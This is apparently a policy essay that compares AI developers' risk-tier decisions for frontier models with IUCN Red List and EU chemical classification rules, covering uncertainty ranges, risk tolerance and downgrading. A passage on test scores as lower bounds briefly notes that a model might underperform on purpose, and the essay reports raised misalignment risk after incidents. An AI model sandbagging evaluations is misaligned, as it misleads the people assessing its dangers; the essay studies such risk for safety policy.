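Developers also skip some evaluations because a model resembles one they have already tested. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that the model wasn't at the frontier. This may well have been reasonable, since OpenAI published test results for a more capable model, o3, two days later. But it was a kind of read-across, and chemical rules would have required a written justification. Anthropic came closer to that standard with Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. It explained in a published report that the model wasn't different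 enough from Claude Opus 4 to require a full evaluation under company policy, and it ran automated tests anyway.

In other cases developers published their assessments late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available as an experimental model in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. During those weeks, outsiders couldn't tell whether the developer had found no danger, had found some, or hadn't looked.

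California's SB 53 has addressed part of this problem since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Like REACH, it requires information before sale, but it lets developers choose which tests to run.

Newer models have created a different kind of gap, because some score too high for existing tests to measure further improvement. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated its cybersecurity tests in this way. Such a model would not qualify as data deficient under IUCN's rule, which allows that category only if the lowest level of risk is still plausible. A near-perfect score on a hard test makes the lowest level implausible. Anthropic has no cybersecurity tiers, but a developer that had them and followed this rule would have to place the model in one of the higher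 ones.

### A "not assessed" label

The older systems suggest that developers should give every model a visible label in every area of danger, including the areas they didn't test, and that a "not assessed" label should carry default safeguards. The labels might work like this:

| Evidence in one area | Label | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate tests put the model below the threshold | Below threshold | No extra ones |
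| Adequate tests of a similar model, at least as capable | Assessed by comparison, with the other model named | Same as for the other model |
| The developer ran tests, but the lowest and highest tiers are both still plausible | Data deficient | Default |
| No adequate tests | Not assessed | Default |

"Data deficient" and "not assessed" need to be separate labels because a developer can fix "not assessed" by running existing tests, while "data deficient" means that somebody has to invent better ones.

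The default matters more than the wording. Applying safeguards by default gives developers a reason to test, because they can remove the safeguards only by showing that the model doesn't need them. Safeguards based on severity alone give developers the same reason.

Choosing the default for an untested area is harder. The formula for chemical mixtures would treat that area as no worse than the tested ones, but a model's skill at writing software is weak evidence of how well it can guide someone through laboratory work. The pH rule is a better precedent because it uses a simple measurement to decide when to assume the worst. For AI, the measurement could be a model's score on standard benchmarks of general ability. A model untested in one area would then get the safeguards of the highest tier that any tested model of similar ability had reached in that area.

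The main objection is that such a rule could penalise small developers. A large company can afford laboratory trials and strong security against theft, but a start-up with 20 employees may not be able to afford either. The default would delay the large company slightly, but could keep the start-up out of the market. It would be particularly hard on developers who publish their model's weights, because they can't maintain a filter on copies that other people run. If small developers left, the safety rule would have helped the largest companies by reducing their competition.

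Most small developers' models would never need the default. A model with low general ability could pass a cheap screening test, and a modified version of a tested model could be assessed by comparison with the original, as long as the changes hadn't added dangerous skills. Small developers who build on the same open model could also share one assessment. REACH lets companies that register the same substance spread the cost by submitting data jointly. Sharing may also improve quality. In 2025 ECHA inspected 13 files from companies that had left a joint submission to file alone, and ChemRadar reports that almost all of them broke the rules.

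REACH also requires less of companies that sell smaller amounts, but copying this rule for AI would be risky. Selling less of a chemical generally means fewer people are exposed to it. A model with few users could still help one of them make a weapon, and anyone who obtained its weights could make as many copies as they liked. A small developer with a very capable model would therefore need to run the same tests as a large one, and a government that wanted to keep small developers in the market might have to pay for those tests.

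## What happens when the data fit more than one category?

Assessors often have enough data to rule out some categories but not enough to settle on one. IUCN tells them to identify every category the data allow, choose one using a consistent attitude to risk, and record the full range. Anthropic and OpenAI face the same problem with their models, but neither has published a rule for how much doubt is enough to put a model in the higher tier.

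### From a range of numbers to a range of categories

A Red List assessor gives a best estimate and a range of plausible values for each quantity, such as population size. IUCN suggests a 90% interval if the figure comes from a statistical method. Otherwise the range can come from one expert's opinion or a group's consensus, as long as the assessor explains the choice. Measurement error usually causes most of the uncertainty, but natural variation and vague terms in the criteria also contribute.

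*Making consistent IUCN classifications under uncertainty* (Akçakaya, Ferson and colleagues, 2000) proposed a way to apply the criteria to these ranges without changing any threshold. The method uses fuzzy arithmetic, and IUCN added it to its guidelines in 2001. A fuzzy number records how plausible each value is. The simplest kind is a triangle whose peak is at the best estimate and whose base spans the plausible range. Fuzzy arithmetic does the same calculation first with the whole range, then with narrower and narrower ranges around the best estimate.

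Suppose a parrot species had about 10,000 mature individuals three generations ago (plausibly 8,000 to 12,500). It now has about 5,200 (plausibly 4,000 to 6,000), and trappers are still catching it.

- **Best estimate of the decline:** 1 − 5,200 ÷ 10,000 = 48%
- **Smallest plausible decline:** 1 − 6,000 ÷ 8,000 = 25%
- **Largest plausible decline:** 1 − 4,000 ÷ 12,500 = 68%

Under criterion A, the best estimate makes the parrot Vulnerable, but it could also be Endangered or not threatened. Under criterion C it is Vulnerable, because every plausible figure for its present population is between 2,500 and 10,000 and its continuing decline is fast enough. A species takes the highest category it qualifies for under any criterion, so the parrot must be either Vulnerable or Endangered.

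The 68% figure combines the largest plausible past population with the smallest plausible present one. If the errors in the two counts are unrelated, they probably aren't both that extreme, so the range is somewhat wide. The range also doesn't show how likely each category is. Other researchers have proposed using Bayesian networks to give each category a probability. *IUCN classifications under uncertainty*, a 2012 commentary, replied that this would need an explicit and objective way to turn uncertain data into likelihoods.

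### Dispute tolerance and risk tolerance

The assessor still has to publish a single category, and two settings affect the choice.

Dispute tolerance is how far the assessor discards extreme values. At 0 the assessor keeps the whole range, and at 1 only the best estimate. For the parrot's decline, it works like this:

| Dispute tolerance | Past population | Present population | Decline | Result under criterion A |
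|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000–12,500 | 4,000–6,000 | 25–68% | Not threatened to Endangered |
| 0.5 | 9,000–11,250 | 4,600–5,600 | 38–59% | Vulnerable or Endangered |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,200 | 48% | Vulnerable |

A high dispute tolerance makes the data look better than they are, so IUCN recommends a low value, usually 0. Assessors may still drop extreme values that reflect an expert's bias.

Risk tolerance is the assessor's attitude to the remaining uncertainty. An assessor with a low risk tolerance is precautionary and lists a species as threatened unless it very probably isn't, while one with a high risk tolerance is evidentiary and does so only on strong evidence. IUCN asks for a "precautionary but realistic" attitude and suggests a value between 0.40 and 0.49, just on the precautionary side of the midpoint.

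A simplified version applies the setting directly to the range of declines, with 0 at the worst end and 1 at the best:

decline used = 68% − risk tolerance × (68% − 25%)

This gives 50.8% at 0.40, which makes the parrot Endangered, and 46.9% at 0.49, which makes it Vulnerable. Both settings are within IUCN's suggested range, so the range is too wide to settle a close case. IUCN also says that when the plausible values, excluding unlikely ones, fit several threatened categories, a precautionary assessor would use the highest category. That would make the parrot Endangered at either setting.

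Sometimes the possible categories aren't next to each other. A species with a very small range might be Endangered if it meets a second condition and Near Threatened if it doesn't. The assessor then chooses the most plausible category and justifies the choice. That category may be Vulnerable, which is between the two.

The public listing shows only the chosen category. The range of possible categories and the assessor's attitude to uncertainty go in the supporting documents, so someone who sees only "Vulnerable" can't tell a clear case from a borderline one.

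### Why every species gets the same setting

If assessors chose their own risk tolerance, a category would partly reflect how cautious the assessor was. An assessor who loved pandas might list a panda as Endangered on the same data that would lead them to list a beetle as Vulnerable. IUCN therefore wants one risk tolerance for the whole global list, which must not depend on a species' ecological or economic importance, its chances of recovery or the cost of saving it. National lists can use a different risk tolerance, because the choice reflects the values of whoever makes it.

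IUCN also warns against worst-case reasoning (a risk tolerance of 0) because it can produce unrealistically cautious listings. The effect would be greatest for poorly studied species, whose estimates have the widest plausible ranges. Many would get a high category mainly because they had not been counted properly.

Chemical law settles the matter with its fixed substitute values for ingredients without an exact ATE. In the European table on REACH Online, the value for an oral ATE somewhere between 300 and 2,000 mg/kg is 500. The midpoint would be 1,150. For a product with 40% of this ingredient and no other toxic ones, the two values give:

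- **With 500:** 100 ÷ (40 ÷ 500) = 1,250 mg/kg, which is in Category 4
- **With 1,150:** 100 ÷ (40 ÷ 1,150) = 2,875 mg/kg, which is above the Category 4 limit

Since 500 is about 12% of the way up the range, the rule works roughly like a risk tolerance of 0.12, which is much more cautious than IUCN's. The rule applies only to mixture calculations, and the 500 doesn't count as a test result. But two suppliers with the same range always get the same answer, so neither can choose a more convenient one.

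### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic planned its Level 3 safeguards before it had a model that clearly needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold for weapons help to stay at Level 2, but had improved on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work. Anthropic decided to use the stronger safeguards for its next most advanced model even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready in time and to start finding and fixing their faults.

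Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks, including those about acquiring viruses, and its behaviour in sessions with experts was more concerning. Some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Anthropic still couldn't say whether the model had crossed the threshold, partly because models take longer to evaluate as they get closer to it.

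Anthropic did rule out Level 4, so in Red List terms the plausible range was Level 2 to Level 3, and the company chose the higher end. It said it might return to Level 2 if further tests showed that the model was below the Level 3 threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, had improved less, and Anthropic judged that it wasn't near the threshold.

Anthropic presented Level 3 as a precaution, but its own policy may have required it. According to its announcement, a model needed the higher level if it reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that it was far enough below. Opus 4 seems to fit the second condition. This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as the chemical rules do when they treat a very acidic substance as corrosive until better data are available.

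### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company treated it as High for biological and chemical weapons without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The test results were mixed:

| Test | Result | Comparison |
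|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | No better than earlier OpenAI models | Above the average human score of 40% |
| Correcting faulty laboratory protocols | Best of the OpenAI models tested | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | Above 63%, below 80% | 63% is the 80th percentile of PhD experts; 80% is the experts' consensus score |
| Ten very hard questions that depend on literature searches | 4 correct | The earlier model o3 averaged 1.5 |

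Seven biosecurity experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and some of the model's mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back months. But the experts worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

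AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that the model performed similarly to earlier ones such as o3, which OpenAI had not placed at High. OpenAI explained that those models were already "on the cusp". Each improvement looked minor, but several together could take a model over the threshold, which is a good reason not to judge each model only by how much it improves on the last one. OpenAI's explanation also suggests that o3 was a close call, which a published range would have shown at the time.

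OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with safeguards that included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some for expert review. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote in a public post, quoted by Fortune (2025), that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could be sure that it was dangerous. In cybersecurity, where ChatGPT agent was also about as capable as o3, OpenAI kept it below High.

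### The models of 2026

OpenAI used the same approach for Astra, but this time it got an answer quickly. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical based on preliminary tests. Without waiting for more evidence, OpenAI tightened security around the model, monitored it for risky actions, and paused internal work with it that didn't meet the new requirements.

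Further tests took 25 days. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen answers in advance, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tried the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks, so on September 1 OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical.

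Anthropic's treatment of uncertainty is harder to predict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September 1, reports three uncertain results with three different outcomes:

| Area | Reason for doubt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Help with novel weapons | Anthropic judged the model below the threshold, "with some uncertainty" | Stayed below |
| Harmful manipulation | The score was in the range for Tier 2, but the test was near its ceiling and used simulated people | "Inconclusive" |
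| Catastrophic harm from misalignment | Recent incidents made Anthropic less sure of its assessment | Risk raised from "very low" to "low" |

Each decision may be reasonable. A test on simulated people, for example, is weak evidence about real ones. But when Anthropic was unsure about Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it put the model in the higher tier, and when it was unsure about novel weapons in 2026, it left Mythos 5.1 in the lower one. Perhaps it was much surer the second time, but in June it had already found the same judgment much less clear for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models (Anthropic). Without a published range and risk tolerance, outsiders can't tell whether the evidence was different or the company had become less cautious.

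MCNAIR independently reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons, and pointed out that this evidence depended on labour-intensive tests with people. The newest automated test MCNAIR knew of for this threshold was from May.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

Completing a dangerous task proves that a model can do it, but a model that fails might either lack the ability or have an ability that the testers didn't bring out. OpenAI therefore calls its evaluations a lower bound on what a model can do, and says that better prompts, extra training, longer runs and better supporting software could reveal more. A model might also underperform on purpose.

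ChatGPT agent provided an accidental example. While the biosecurity organisation SecureBio was testing it, the agent apparently changed and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of a long series of searches and calculations. It then scored below o3 on some sets of questions. It presumably hadn't become worse at biology, but someone who saw only the scores could have thought so.

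Outside help can make a similar difference. None of the OpenAI models tested could complete a simulated attack on an online retailer, either alone or with hints, but three of them could do it reliably when given part of the solution code. The unaided result would therefore understate the danger from a hacker who could write that part.

Scores can also be too high. A model with internet access may find the answers online. After OpenAI did more to remove contaminated questions, o3's score for correcting protocols fell below the 43% the company had first published. A score is a lower bound only if the test is free of these problems and measures the dangerous ability itself.

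The published error bars don't cover most of this uncertainty. OpenAI calculates its 95% intervals by resampling a model's repeated attempts at the same questions. This measures how much the score varies by chance between attempts, but not how much it depends on which questions the testers picked. If a model always gets the same four of ten questions right, the interval has zero width. But if those ten are a random sample of all such questions, the model's success rate on the full set could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

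A safety margin is meant to allow for abilities that the tests missed. Suppose the threshold is 60% on some test, and better methods have raised earlier models' scores by up to 20 points after release. With a 20-point margin, the developer would treat any model that scored 40% or more as possibly over the threshold. Anthropic's condition that a model be "sufficiently far below" a threshold worked this way, but Anthropic didn't specify how far was sufficient.

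A margin and a plausible range can account for the same uncertainty. A model that scored 45% would have a plausible range of 45% to 65%, which already includes the threshold. Adding a margin to that range would count the same 20 points twice.

The right size for the margin is hard to determine. Anthropic's early tests could not establish the sixfold buffer in its first policy. One practical approach is to retest older models with the latest tools and measure how much their scores rise, although a new technique could bring a larger jump than any before it.

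### Would "cannot rule out" eventually cover every model?

A developer could follow the Red List by publishing each model's tier with the range of plausible tiers, and by using one fixed risk tolerance for all its models. Claude Opus 4 would have been listed as "Level 3, range 2–3". Where precise estimates are impossible, the range can be rough. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends using broad bands for likelihood and severity, such as bands that each span a factor of ten, and recording the evidence and assumptions.

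A tier for models whose danger a developer "cannot rule out" could still end up including every model, and some evidence supports this worry. OpenAI used almost the same precautionary wording for GPT-5 (OpenAI) as it had for ChatGPT agent a few weeks earlier, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 under Level 3 too (Anthropic).

But not every new model has been put in a higher tier. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4 out of Level 3, and OpenAI kept ChatGPT agent below High in cybersecurity. Some models also belong in the higher tier on the evidence. By September 2026 Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, so its classification was no longer a precaution. If every new model has a dangerous ability, they should all be in the tier for that ability.

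A fixed risk tolerance helps with the models that are there only because of doubt. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" means a risk tolerance of 0, which is the worst-case reasoning that IUCN warns against. Suppose the threshold is a ten-point gain in a laboratory trial. Model X has a plausible gain of 0 to 12 points, and Model Y has one of 6 to 20 points. The parrot calculation gives:

| Risk tolerance | Model X | Model Y |
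|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 points, higher tier | 20 points, higher tier |
| 0.12 | 10.6 points, higher tier | 18.3 points, higher tier |
| 0.2 | 9.6 points, lower tier | 17.2 points, lower limit exceeded, higher tier |
| 0.45 | 6.6 points, lower tier | 13.7 points, higher tier |

The rule can distinguish the two models at 0.2 but not at 0. AI developers should probably be more cautious than IUCN, because missing a model that helps someone start a pandemic would be far worse than adding unnecessary safeguards. Choosing the exact value means judging how much risk is acceptable, so there is a good case for leaving it to a regulator. A developer that chose the value separately for each model could get whichever tier it wanted.

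The rule should still require developers to support the upper end of the range with evidence, such as the interval from a trial plus the gains they have measured on older models. Otherwise every range would reach the top tier, because anyone can imagine a future technique that would make a weak model dangerous. A near-perfect test score doesn't show the upper limit of a model's ability, so the developer would have to use the higher tier until it had built a harder test.

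## How does a species, chemical or model change category?

A category based on uncertain data will sometimes be wrong, and a correct one can go out of date. On the Red List, a species can move to a higher-risk category immediately but usually has to wait five years to move to a lower one. The EU took five years to put a cancer warning on powdered titanium dioxide, a common white pigment, and nearly four more to remove it. AI developers have explained in some detail what puts a model in a higher tier, but have written much less about what would move it back to a lower one.

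### Up at once, down after five years

IUCN tells assessors to move a species to a higher-risk category without delay. They can move it to a lower-risk one only if it has met none of the criteria for its old category for at least five years. If the old category was a mistake, they can correct it without that wait, but they must first re-evaluate the species against all the criteria. Without this re-evaluation, someone who found an error in a tree species' range map might lower its category without noticing that its population had halved.

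The five-year wait before a species can move to a lower category begins when it first qualifies for that category. A bird that first qualified in 2019 could therefore move down in 2024, even if its last assessment was in 2023. If nobody knows when it first qualified, the wait begins with the current assessment.

Waiting before moving a species to a lower category makes it more likely that the recovery is real, because a small population can cross a threshold after one good breeding season and fall back after one bad winter. But a delay can't prevent a later collapse. *Downlisting and recovery of species assessed by the IUCN* (Lin, Fuller and colleagues, 2025) describes the woylie, a small Australian marsupial that recovered and came off state, national and international threatened lists in 1996. Its numbers fell by about 75% between 2001 and 2006, and it returned to the Red List as Endangered.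 The only protections against that are continued monitoring and the rule that lets assessors raise a category at once.

Few species recover enough to move to a lower-risk category. Lin and colleagues counted 1,505 species whose category at the end of 2024 differed from their 2007 category because of a real change in their situation. About 85% had moved to a higher-risk category, and only 222 of the 163,040 assessed species had moved to a lower one.

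EU chemical law has a milder version of the same asymmetry. A supplier that learns a product is more hazardous than its label indicates must update the label without undue delay, but has 18 months for most other changes.

### Why the category changed

Assessors must also record why a species changed category, using one of these codes:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Genuine | The species' situation really improved or worsened |
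| New information | Better data on its numbers, range or rate of decline |
| Taxonomy | Biologists split the species, merged it with another or stopped recognising it |
| Criteria revision | IUCN changed the criteria |
| Misinterpretation | An earlier assessor misunderstood the criteria |
| Incorrect data | An earlier assessor used the wrong data, such as figures for another species |
| Other | For example, a change in the assessor's attitude to risk |

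Often more than one thing has changed, but assessors can't combine "genuine" with another code. They may use "genuine" only if the real change was big enough to cross the threshold by itself. IUCN gives the example of two imaginary species that were both Endangered, with 150 mature individuals each, and now have 400 each. The threshold between Endangered and Vulnerable is 250.

| | Species A | Species B |
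|---|---|---|
| Known population at the last assessment | 150 | 150 |
| The same population now | 350 | 200 |
| Individuals in a newly discovered population | 50 | 200 |
| Total now | 400 | 400 |
| Code | Genuine | New information |

Species A would have crossed the threshold even without the discovery, because its known population grew to 350, but Species B would not have, because its known population reached only 200. Species B probably should have been Vulnerable all along, since counting the undiscovered population would have brought its earlier total to about 350.

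The code also affects when a species can change category. The five-year rule applies only to genuine changes, according to the Global Tree Specialist Group's *Global Tree Assessment* (2026), a guide to reassessing trees. Species A must therefore wait, while species B can become Vulnerable immediately.

This gives an impatient assessor a reason to choose "new information". The same guide requires a written justification for genuine changes but treats it only as good practice for other changes. In a system under commercial pressure, it would make more sense to require the strongest justification for the codes that avoid the wait.

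### The Red List Index

IUCN needs the codes for the Red List Index, which tracks whether a group of species is moving towards extinction. Each species scores 0 for Least Concern, 1 for Near Threatened, 2 for Vulnerable, 3 for Endangered, 4 for Critically Endangered and 5 for extinct. The index leaves out Data Deficient species.

index = 1 − total score ÷ (5 × number of species)

An index of 1 means that every species is Least Concern, and 0 means that they are all extinct.

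Suppose a group has ten frog species, of which two are Endangered and eight are Least Concern. Their total score is 6, so the index is 1 − 6 ÷ 50 = 0.88. A survey then finds that one of the Endangered frogs is more common than previously thought, and assessors move it to Vulnerable. The index is now 0.90, which looks like a recovery although the frog's actual status hasn't changed. To avoid this, the people who calculate the index correct the earlier figure to 0.90, so the trend is flat. If the frog had really recovered, the earlier figure would stay at 0.88 and the index would rise.

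Without this correction, the index would mostly measure changes in biologists' knowledge rather than changes in extinction risk. Lin and colleagues report that only 5% to 33% of each year's category changes between 2007 and 2024 were genuine.

Assessors sometimes also have to work out when a change happened. They moved the Ethiopian bush-crow from Vulnerable to Endangered in 2005, but later data showed that its decline had probably passed 50% between 1994 and 2000. The index therefore records the change as happening in that earlier period.

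AI developers could use the same distinction. If more models enter the top tier next year, the reason may be more capable models, better tests or more cautious developers. A count of models in each tier wouldn't show which of these happened unless it included reason codes.

### The turtle and the spoonbill

In October 2025, IUCN moved the green turtle from Endangered to Least Concern, three categories down. *The Conservation Status of Green Turtle Populations Worldwide* (Rguez-Baron, Allen and colleagues) reports that nesting had increased by 28% overall at the assessed sites. The turtles are still far less numerous than before people began exploiting them, and 4 of the 11 regional subpopulations are declining. Assessors rated the subpopulations separately for the first time, listing five as Least Concern, two as Near Threatened, three as Vulnerable and one as Endangered.

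Some conservationists worried about the effect of the new label. Katharine Hart, a turtle biologist in Turks and Caicos, where turtle fishing is legal, told Inside Climate News that it "takes away part of our leverage to conserve them" (*After Decades of Protections, Green Sea Turtles Have Been Saved*). She may be right, but losing leverage doesn't make the category wrong.

There was a much longer dispute over the black-faced spoonbill, a wading bird of East Asian coasts. Counts had risen from 535 birds in 1997 to 6,162 in 2022, so in 2024 BirdLife International, which assesses all birds for the Red List, proposed moving the species from Endangered to Least Concern. The public forum page for BirdLife International's *Black-faced Spoonbill (Platalea minor)* contains the argument that followed.

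BirdLife International posts proposed category changes on this forum and takes comments in two rounds. BirdLife scheduled the first round of 2026 for 1 to 17 May, with preliminary decisions due on 22 May. The second ran until 31 May, with final decisions due on 8 June. The second round lets commenters respond to the assessors' reasoning as well as to the original proposal. IUCN reviews the assessments before publishing them.

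Some comments on the spoonbill described threats to the bird. Solar farms were replacing fish ponds in Taiwan, where most of the birds spend the winter, and crowded flocks had suffered outbreaks of botulism. At one Korean reservoir in 2019, only 15 chicks from 230 nests survived predators. Other comments were about the consequences of changing the bird's category. SAVE International, a campaign group, accepted the population figures but opposed the change because campaigners had used the bird to help defeat an airport and other projects on wetlands.

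BirdLife International answered that it couldn't keep a species in a higher category to protect its funding. But it accepted that the habitat evidence mattered, and changed its proposal for the black-faced spoonbill to Near Threatened. Eleven researchers and conservationists then asked for a postponement. They also complained that almost everyone using the forum was an English speaker and that much of the relevant data was unpublished or in other languages. The assessors postponed the decision for a year and concluded that they had underestimated the threats. Because they expected the population to start declining and it had far fewer than 10,000 mature individuals, the species qualified as Vulnerable under criterion C. IUCN accepted this, according to *Black-faced Spoonbill Downgraded to Vulnerable*, an announcement by NEASPEC, an environmental programme run by governments in North-East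 Asia.

The result changed by two categories after the consultation brought in data the assessors hadn't considered. The forecast of a decline could be wrong. The population was still growing, by 1.3% in the 2025 count, and many of the people who supplied the evidence for the forecast wanted a higher category. But the objectors had to fit their evidence to a published criterion, and the arguments about leverage and funding didn't count.

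The evidence that a lower category reduces funding is also fairly thin. Some funds do favour species in the higher categories, and policies in China and South Korea refer directly to the Red List. But Lin and colleagues cite a study in which the EU's main conservation fund gave a disproportionate share of its money to Least Concern species. They found little research on what happens to a species' funding after it moves down. (At least three of them had opposed the original spoonbill proposal, so they had no obvious reason to play down the danger.)

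Involving local experts and others who work on a species' conservation early may prevent some disputes over its reclassification. The saiga antelope moved from Critically Endangered to Near Threatened in 2023 with little controversy, after such people took part in the reassessment.

### Petitions

Anyone who disagrees with a published listing can challenge it under the procedure in IUCN's rules for 2017 to 2020 (IUCN, 2016). IUCN first puts the challenger in touch with the responsible assessors, and most of the later steps apply only if they can't agree. A formal petition can be at most two pages long and must be based on the criteria, not on political, emotional or economic arguments.

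The two sides have four months to agree. If they don't, each has another four months to write a justification of up to eight pages, using data that are public or available to the standards committee. The committee sends the justifications to independent reviewers and rules within four months. With the shorter steps in between, the whole process can take about 14 months. IUCN publishes the ruling, both justifications and the reviews, without the reviewers' names.

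A petition against a species' listing lapses if the petitioner misses the deadline for a justification. If the assessors miss it, the petition goes ahead without them, so they can't protect a listing by failing to reply. A second petition on the same species needs new information. IUCN's secretariat has no right to intervene.

An AI developer could adopt a version of this procedure, but outsiders would need evidence and clear criteria to challenge a model's tier. A spoonbill expert can count spoonbills, but someone who doubts a model's tier may not have the test results or a version of the model without refusals, and the threshold may be too imprecise to show that the developer misapplied it.

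### Titanium dioxide

The EU sets harmonised classifications mainly for the most serious health hazards, such as cancer. A national authority usually starts the process by sending a proposal to ECHA, but a company can send one if the substance has no entry for that hazard. ECHA invites public comments for 60 days. Its Committee for Risk Assessment, whose members come from EU countries, then has 18 months to give a scientific opinion. The European Commission decides whether to write the classification into law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments can object. A company with new evidence against an existing entry must take it to a national authority.

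In 2016, France's food and occupational safety agency proposed classifying titanium dioxide as a carcinogen, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025). The pigment is in paints, medicines, foods and toys. France wanted Category 1B, for presumed carcinogens, but the European Chemicals Agency's committee supported only Category 2, for suspected ones. The Commission adopted Category 2 in 2019 for powders in which at least 1% of the particles are 10 micrometres across or smaller. The labelling rules took effect in October 2021.

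The decision depended heavily on one experiment, the Heinrich study, in which rats that inhaled very fine titanium dioxide developed lung tumours. Rats can get tumours from many kinds of dust if they inhale so much that their lungs can't clear it. The committee therefore had to estimate how full the rats' lungs had been, which meant converting the mass of dust into a volume:

volume = mass ÷ density

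The committee used the density of the individual particles, but very fine particles stick together in clumps that are less dense because they have empty space inside. If the clumps were half as dense, the same mass of dust would fill twice as much of the lung. The committee might then have underestimated the overload and relied too much on the tumours.

Companies that make or use the pigment sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. The judges considered the density mistake a "manifest error" that left the study too unreliable to support the decision (Chambers' *Titanium dioxide general court strikes down classification as human carcinogen*). They also held that CLP covers substances with an intrinsic property of causing cancer, whereas this danger depended on the form, size and amount of the particles (Next in Beauty's *The Court of Justice of the EU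 confirms the annulment*).

France and the Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had overstepped their role in reviewing the science and had misread "intrinsic properties" (Mondaq's *European Court of Justice upholds decision annulling harmonized classification and labeling*). In February 2025, an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended overturning the annulment (Mondaq's *Titanium dioxide the Court of Justice upholds the annulment of TiO₂ classification*).

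The Court of Justice didn't follow that advice. On 1 August 2025 it agreed that the lower court had exceeded the limits of its review, but upheld the annulment because the committee hadn't considered everything relevant to the study. The classification became invalid and the labelling duty ended at once, according to the German testing laboratory eco-INSTITUT (2025). The annulment had no effect during the appeal, so companies had used the warning for nearly four years, mostly after a court had rejected it.

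The judges removed the classification of titanium dioxide dust because they found a flaw in the reasoning behind it, but they didn't work out the right one. The judgment therefore doesn't mean that the dust is safe. Suppliers must again decide for themselves whether their powders need a cancer warning. A Red List petition is better in this respect because the committee that hears it can settle the species' category.

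Bailleux, a legal scholar, points out that the Court of Justice also left open what "intrinsic" means. AI developers will face a similar question. If a model can break into a bank only when someone connects it to specialised software and lets it run for a week, a developer might argue that the danger comes from the software. A test protocol that fixes the running time as well as the tools would prevent this dispute.

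### Moving a model down

If further tests had led Anthropic to move Claude Opus 4 down to Level 2, the Red List's code for the move would have been "new information", because only Anthropic's knowledge of the model would have changed.

Most moves down for existing models would probably be like this. Unlike a bird population, which can recover, a model keeps the same weights unless somebody retrains it. Outside changes could genuinely reduce the danger, for example if software makers fixed the flaws that a model could exploit, but that would matter only for a tier based on risk. The Red List's waiting period doesn't apply to changes that aren't genuine. If AI developers copied that exemption, they would hardly ever have to wait before moving a model down.

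There is still a good reason to wait, because a few months of outside use can reveal abilities that the developer's tests missed.

In the EU's AI Act, the waiting period applies to requests for reassessment. A developer can first ask for one six months after the Commission designates its model as having systemic risk, and must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

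This prevents a developer from repeating the same argument every week, but it may not help one that was right the first time, because, read strictly, a mistake in the original decision isn't a reason that has arisen since. The developer would have to go to court, and a case as slow as the one on titanium dioxide would take longer than the model stays in use. IUCN's approach seems better. It fully re-evaluates the species, then corrects the error immediately.

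### When is an updated model a new one?

Before reassessing a tree species, an assessor has to check whether biologists still treat it as the same species. If they have split it in two, each new species needs its own assessment, and the assessor must show that the split has been published or accepted for publication.

One of IUCN's examples shows how much this can matter. A species with 600 mature individuals is Vulnerable. Biologists then discover that it is really two species, one with a stable population of 540 and one that has fallen from 60 to 40. The larger one is still Vulnerable, but the smaller one is Critically Endangered. The combined total had hidden it. (The code for the smaller species is "genuine", because with 60 individuals it would have been Endangered at the last assessment and it has since got worse.)

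A single tier for a family of AI models could hide a dangerous member in the same way. Developers often sell several sizes and versions under one name, and may update a model without renaming it. A tier should therefore apply to an exact version and the tools the developer tested it with.

But fully evaluating every small update would take too long, so there has to be a rule for when a new evaluation is due. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 base theirs on computing power. Everything a developer builds on one large training run counts as the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, and hardly any fine-tuning comes close to that. The rule is sensible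 for deciding who does the paperwork, but a much smaller amount of training on laboratory protocols could make a model more dangerous.

Anthropic's 2025 policy was closer to what a risk tier needs. It required a full evaluation if a model was notably more capable than the last one, meaning a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). It also required one after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements, even if no single update was large.

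That second condition deals with gradual change. Developers should always compare a new version with the last one that had a full evaluation. Suppose a developer runs a full evaluation only when a score has risen by 20%, and each update raises it by 8%. Comparing each update with the last fully evaluated version triggers an evaluation at the third update, when the score has risen by 26% (1.08³ ≈ 1.26), whereas comparing it with the previous update never does.

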